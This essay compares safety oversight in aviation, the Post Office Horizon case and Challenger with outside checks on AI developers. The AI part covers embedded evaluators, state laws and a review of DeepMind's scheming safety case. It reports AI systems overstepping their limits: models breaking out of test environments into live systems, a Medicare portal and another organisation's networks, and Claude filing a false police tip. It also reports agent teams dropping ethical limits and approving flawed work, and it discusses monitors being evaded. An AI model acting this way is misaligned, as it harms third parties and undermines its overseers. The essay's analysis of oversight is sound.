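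Before an aircraft carries passengers, its manufacturer must convince a regulator that the design is safe, a process called certification. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). After a crash, a separate body investigates. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board, which can criticise the FAA, airlines and manufacturers but cannot order any of them to change. Under international rules, the purpose of such an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

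In a 2024 study, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated passengers' risk of dying on commercial flights worldwide:

| Years | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, but these figures cannot show how much of the fall was due to incident reports and investigations. Engines, weather radar and ground-warning devices improved over the same years. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) credits an approach that treats safety as a property of the whole system. Many of the technical improvements were responses to investigations, so the causes are hard to separate.

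### Who knew what about the 737 MAX

The last row of the table includes two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. One killed 189 people off Indonesia in October 2018, and the other killed 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019. On both flights a faulty sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some steep manoeuvres. The original design could move the horizontal part of the tail by only 0.6 degrees and needed readings from two kinds of sensor before it acted. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and allowed it to move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time based on a single sensor.

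Official inquiries later established how the knowledge was distributed. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS acted wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing nevertheless assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS.

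The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed did not. Those officials agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most pilots first heard of it after the Indonesian crash.

The day before that crash, different pilots on the same aircraft dealt with the fault by switching off the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. They left this step out of their written report, so the next crew did not learn of it. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the problem. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

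The FAA had delegated much of the certification to a unit of about 1,500 Boeing employees, and an FAA office of roughly 40 people oversaw them. The employees who approved designs for the FAA reported to Boeing managers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of those who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Several employees in the unit knew about the ten-second simulator result, but the House committee found no sign that they had told the FAA.

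Delegation alone does not explain the crashes, since regulators had relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades while flying became safer. Those engineers often know the design best. But an FAA official could not question a change that nobody had told him about, and the people best placed to tell him depended on Boeing for their careers.

### How the Post Office trusted its computer

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 local post office managers and staff of crimes such as theft and false accounting, using evidence from an accounting system called Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied, calculated how much money each branch should have. If a branch had less, the sub-postmaster who ran it usually had to make up the difference.

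Sub-postmasters could not inspect the data behind a shortfall. Some made up the money from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew to be wrong so that they could open the next day, and the Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting. Many who rang its helpline remember being told that nobody else had such problems.

The law made Horizon hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. After Parliament removed that requirement, courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. Defendants had to find that evidence, but Fujitsu held most of the error records.

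Lee Castleton, who had called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls at his branch in Bridlington, lost a civil case in 2007. The judge concluded that Horizon must have been working properly and ordered him to pay about £26,000. Castleton, who could not afford a lawyer, also had to pay £321,000 in legal costs, and went bankrupt. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Days before the trial, Post Office lawyers had received a document about a Horizon bug that affected about 60 branches, but they did not give it to her defence.

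A court that saw one case at a time could easily misjudge evidence from Horizon. Suppose there were 12,000 branches and Horizon was right about 99.9 per cent of them each year. It would still create false shortfalls at 12 branches a year, or 120 over a decade. The defendants were the people whose accounts did not balance, so Horizon's general reliability was little guide to whether any one of them had stolen money.

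Post Office managers had stronger evidence of faults in Horizon than the courts did, and still defended the system. In 2013 investigators hired by the Post Office reported bugs in Horizon, and one of its own lawyers warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified in several trials was an unreliable witness. The Post Office also wrongly denied for years that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. By then, admitting a serious fault would have cast doubt on hundreds of convictions that the Post Office had obtained as both alleged victim and prosecutor.

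The truth came out mainly because outsiders pursued it. Journalists found people with similar stories, and 555 sub-postmasters sued together, which gave them access to Fujitsu's error records. In 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024. Sub-postmasters who reported a shortfall could be taken to court, whereas pilots who report a near miss get some protection.

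### Why Challenger's warnings came to seem normal

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, were supposed to seal the joint, but the cold had made the rubber too stiff to do so.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. The designers had not expected gas to damage the rings. When it did on a flight in 1981, engineers studied the damage and decided that the joint still had enough safety margin. Later flights returned safely with worse damage, and each time the engineers accepted a little more of it as normal. Each decision seemed reasonable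 given the one before, but nobody would have accepted the final level of damage at the start. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers objected that the data did not prove a link between cold and damage. Thiokol's managers then spoke among themselves, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They reversed the recommendation.

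The data linked cold to O-ring damage more strongly than the discussion suggested. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found damage on all four of the coldest flights but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. The engineers would have seen this pattern if they had compared the flights with damage to those without it. The group therefore did worse than its best-informed members, who had recommended waiting even without that comparison.

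Others place more weight on pressure and plain mistakes. *Accidents, Normal* treats Challenger as an avoidable accident in which designers, managers and workers all made large errors. Leveson and colleagues point to false confidence in the second O-ring, which failed along with the first. These accounts can be combined with Vaughan's, since a tight schedule makes it easier to accept one more small departure. The pattern recurred in 2003, when foam fatally damaged Columbia after striking shuttles on many earlier flights. Before that accident, NASA had given shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a space station construction deadline.

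### When structure helps groups of AI agents

Nobody can run the Challenger decision again with the same people, so it is hard to know whether a different structure would have saved the shuttle. Researchers can rerun decisions with AI agents. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compared organising agents better with using a more capable model. In one task, 16 cards held clues to which of 12 answers was correct, and no agent saw enough cards to find it. Four agents each reported on four cards, a program checked each report against its card, and a final agent received all the valid clues in one table.

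With this arrangement, a small model solved every problem. A model almost nine times its size, which used the same cards without the checked table, scored 58 percentage points lower. When only three agents took part and saw two cards each, the small model was right 26 per cent of the time, because important clues never reached the table. In another task, accuracy was 50 points higher when each report was checked against its source than when only its format was checked.

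In three of Han's tasks, the added structure did not help the stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it still helped DeepSeek V3.2 a lot. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) similarly found that fixed roles helped weaker models, while strong ones did better when they organised themselves.

A team's performance also depends on which model fills each role. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026), a strong model directing a weak one solved 62 per cent of 200 programming tasks, compared with 60 per cent for the strong model alone and 51 per cent for the weak one. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), a team with three different models as planner, checker and worker scored 83.8 per cent, compared with 68 to 73 per cent for teams that used one model in all three roles. But a team of two different models scored 80.4 per cent, so the third role added little.

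Adding agents can also lower performance. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) cites a finding that it did so by 39 to 70 per cent on planning tasks whose steps had to be done in order. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends comparing a team with the best single agent available, not the average one.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 12 business tasks, either as a single agent or as an organisation of several agents. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations met the business goals better but broke more of the developer's ethical guidelines. Human raters scored the ethics of a sample of 74 consulting proposals out of 1. Proposals from single agents averaged 0.72, and those from organisations averaged 0.38.

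The transcripts resemble parts of the human cases. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, dropped ethical limits that their instructions did not repeat. Some agents that raised concerns got no reply, and the other agents then left them off later emails. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work. In one case, an agent approved a strategy that promoted misinformation, although it had written a more balanced one itself.

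The gap depended on the model and the task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5 it almost disappeared in consulting and in a hospital task, but not in a news-recommendation task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models. An organisation therefore has to test the team it plans to use, because testing the members individually does not show how the team will behave.

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system in which one agent writes, another checks the text against its sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. Across 474 writing projects, the checker rejected 52 per cent of the drafts it reviewed because it judged that they contained unsupported claims. Waites did not compare the system with a single agent or have independent experts assess the checker's verdicts, so the figure does not show that the structure made the final texts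 more accurate.

Such a system can enforce some rules more strictly than a human organisation can. An employer can tell a reviewer not to look at a file, but an agent without access to the file cannot open it. Other differences weaken the comparison with people. Han simulated agents that had something to gain from false reports, and inspecting 10 per cent of their reports raised accuracy from about 27 to 54 per cent. When Han put real language models in that position, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the experiment could not show whether inspections would deter false reports. Unlike the Boeing employees and Post Office managers, these models had no careers or reputations to protect.

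## Outside checks on AI developers

The people who build the most capable AI systems can damage their careers and reputations by reporting faults in their own work. Outsiders have had little chance to find those faults. Until recently, a developer typically gave an outside group a nearly finished model for a week or two before release. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the UK's AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, spent eight days testing early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

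Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such tests come too late. A developer's own staff may use a model long before its release, so it could do damage before any outsider sees it. Safety also depends on how the developer monitors and controls the model, which nobody can learn from testing the model alone.

### Evaluators at Anthropic

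METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI, reviewed several companies early in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and decided which non-public information it could disclose. In August, METR staff began working inside Anthropic. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six of them have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as "employee-like". Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it cannot veto METR's conclusions.

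METR first looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

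Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists, but have to rely on METR's word for what it shows.

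The public still learned something new from the assessment. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

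In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisors away. METR's public disagreement over the warning threshold is some evidence of independence, though it would be stronger evidence if the finding had threatened something Anthropic badly wanted to do.

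### Evaluators at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

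Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception, and it takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

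Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders had no chance to test before. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. The restriction is serious because the main argument for embedding evaluators was that problems can arise before release.

Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

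NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected to this and to the evaluators' lack of access to the company's internal messages, because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. The Boeing case lends some support to Von Arx's objection, since the FAA officials who needed to know about the change to MCAS did not know to ask about it.

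### What three state laws require

Evaluators work at AI developers by invitation, but American state laws apply to developers without their consent. These laws concern the company that builds the model, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns the people who oversee a particular high-risk system.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers.

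New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

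Because developers write their own frameworks, it is easier to check whether a company followed its framework than whether that framework was strong enough. An auditor who checked only for compliance would have to pass a company that followed a weak framework. California also defines critical safety incidents narrowly, broadly limiting them to those that involve death or injury, a catastrophe, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

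### An outside review of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Its tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

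*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company.

Barrett and colleagues looked especially closely at an assumption about human oversight. DeepMind held that people working under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind described its evidence as threat modelling and examples, but Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper. They found only a short passage asserting that such oversight had been enough to stop all but the most skilled human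 saboteurs.

The reviewers then looked for counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a mistaken software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In each case one bad change passed the ordinary checks, and nobody had to hide anything. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and both accidents happened at other companies. Still, the CrowdStrike crash alone refutes the general claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

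Barrett and colleagues also questioned the comparison between an AI system and an employee. An AI can work faster than a person and produce more than people can review, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. The people reviewing its work may be tired of alerts, short of time or too ready to trust it. DeepMind had not specified what the oversight would consist of in practice.

The reviewers could inspect the safety case's logic and judge how much the published test results supported it. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in actual use. They could not find out which teams used the model, whether "internal deployment" included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to release the model. The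 review therefore shows gaps in the argument, but it does not show that the model was dangerous.

DeepMind made this criticism possible by publishing its argument and tests. A more secretive company could have avoided such criticism. The review also came late, in April 2026, ten months after the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind's document describing the model.

### How long errors take to come to light

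Several incidents in 2026 show how long an error can go unnoticed or unreported:

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Models exceed the limits of a UK AISI test | Test began 25 July | AISI noticed on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August |
| Claude submits a false tip to a police website | July | About two months later |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June | The government heard in September |
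| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters another organisation's systems | January | August or early September |

OpenAI (2026) describes the quickest of these discoveries. AISI was running the test itself, and its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff contained the activity within about an hour. The false tip, by contrast, went to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, where it arrived among other submissions and was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this group of incidents had minimal real-world impact. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the Australian prime minister also called the direct effects of the Medicare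 breach minor, but the incident itself "completely unacceptable".

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that this prompted the company to search its own records, where it found three cases of unauthorised access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some relevant transcripts, the records of what the models had done. In August, staff collecting material for METR found these transcripts, which contained a fourth case, the January incident. Assembling records for outside evaluators can thus help a company find an error before the evaluators have read anything.

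OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* dates GPT-5.6 Sol to 9 July, and UK AISI had published a test of GPT-6 Astra by 28 September. The intervals between these models were therefore about three months or less. OpenAI released at least one new model between the Medicare breach and the month the Australian government heard about it. By the time Anthropic reported the January incident, AISI had tested the much newer Claude Mythos 5. If such an incident reveals a fault in how a company trains or tests its models, the fault may have affected the next model before anyone outside the company can respond.

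These four cases cannot establish a typical delay, because they exclude errors that nobody has found. The new reporting deadlines might not have shortened the delays. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it does not limit the months before discovery. The four cases also may not have counted as critical safety incidents, since none is known to have killed or injured anyone.

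### Readable evidence and time to act

Independent evaluators still need evidence they can interpret. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several AI companies and AISI recommended more work on this method, but warned that the opportunity to use it might not last.

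*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that UK AISI published in May 2026, extended the warning to other methods. They interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, although UK AISI considered that existing techniques still largely worked well. In December, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. Other methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning. Transluce's access to the unedited reasoning of OpenAI's models will be less useful if that reasoning omits how a model reached its answer.

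Evaluators also need time. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are longer than either interval between the company's releases from April to September. Even timely findings have no effect unless someone acts on them. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the board's oversight committee, but its published terms give it no power to stop a release. Evaluators in this position can notice and judge problems, but the company keeps the power to intervene unless a government takes it.

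### How checking could keep up with development

Some people want AI to have institutions like those that made flying safer. Barrett and colleagues point out that oversight in aviation, nuclear power and medicine always includes examining how the manufacturer works as well as testing the product. The best argument for this approach is that no one person has to understand the whole system, and organisations can learn from each other's failures. Anthropic's search of its records after OpenAI's disclosure is a small example of such learning.

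The main objection is speed. Flying became safer over decades, and many of the lessons came from crashes. AI regulators may have only months before the next model, and a sufficiently serious failure might leave no chance to learn from it. Models, unlike aircraft, can also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good test results may be weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

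Others think AI will have to do most of the checking, because people cannot read enough. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, a person working 1,800 hours a year would have needed about 85 years to review the flagged transcripts. Claude's review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

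But that result depends on how well Claude recognises misbehaviour by Claude. If a model and its checker share a blind spot, a second search may miss the same things as the first, just as panels of AI judges tend to make the same errors. Anthropic had also used AI agents for the original search, which overlooked the transcripts containing the January incident. People can test an AI checker on planted cases, but this is much harder for fuzzy tasks.

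A third group wants development to slow down until checking catches up. Their best argument rests on METR's estimate. If models are improving twice as fast as before, an 11-week assessment now spans as much progress as 22 weeks used to, so evaluators fall further behind even if they work just as well. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. He opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

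The main objection to slowing down is that a company or country that does so alone may fall behind less careful rivals. An agreement among all of them would need a way to detect cheating, and Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying such commitments. A slowdown would therefore depend on the same evaluators whose access and independence are in dispute. A ninety-day wait might have been long enough for the false police tip to come to light, but not the January incident, and it would be too short for Apollo's four-month assessment.
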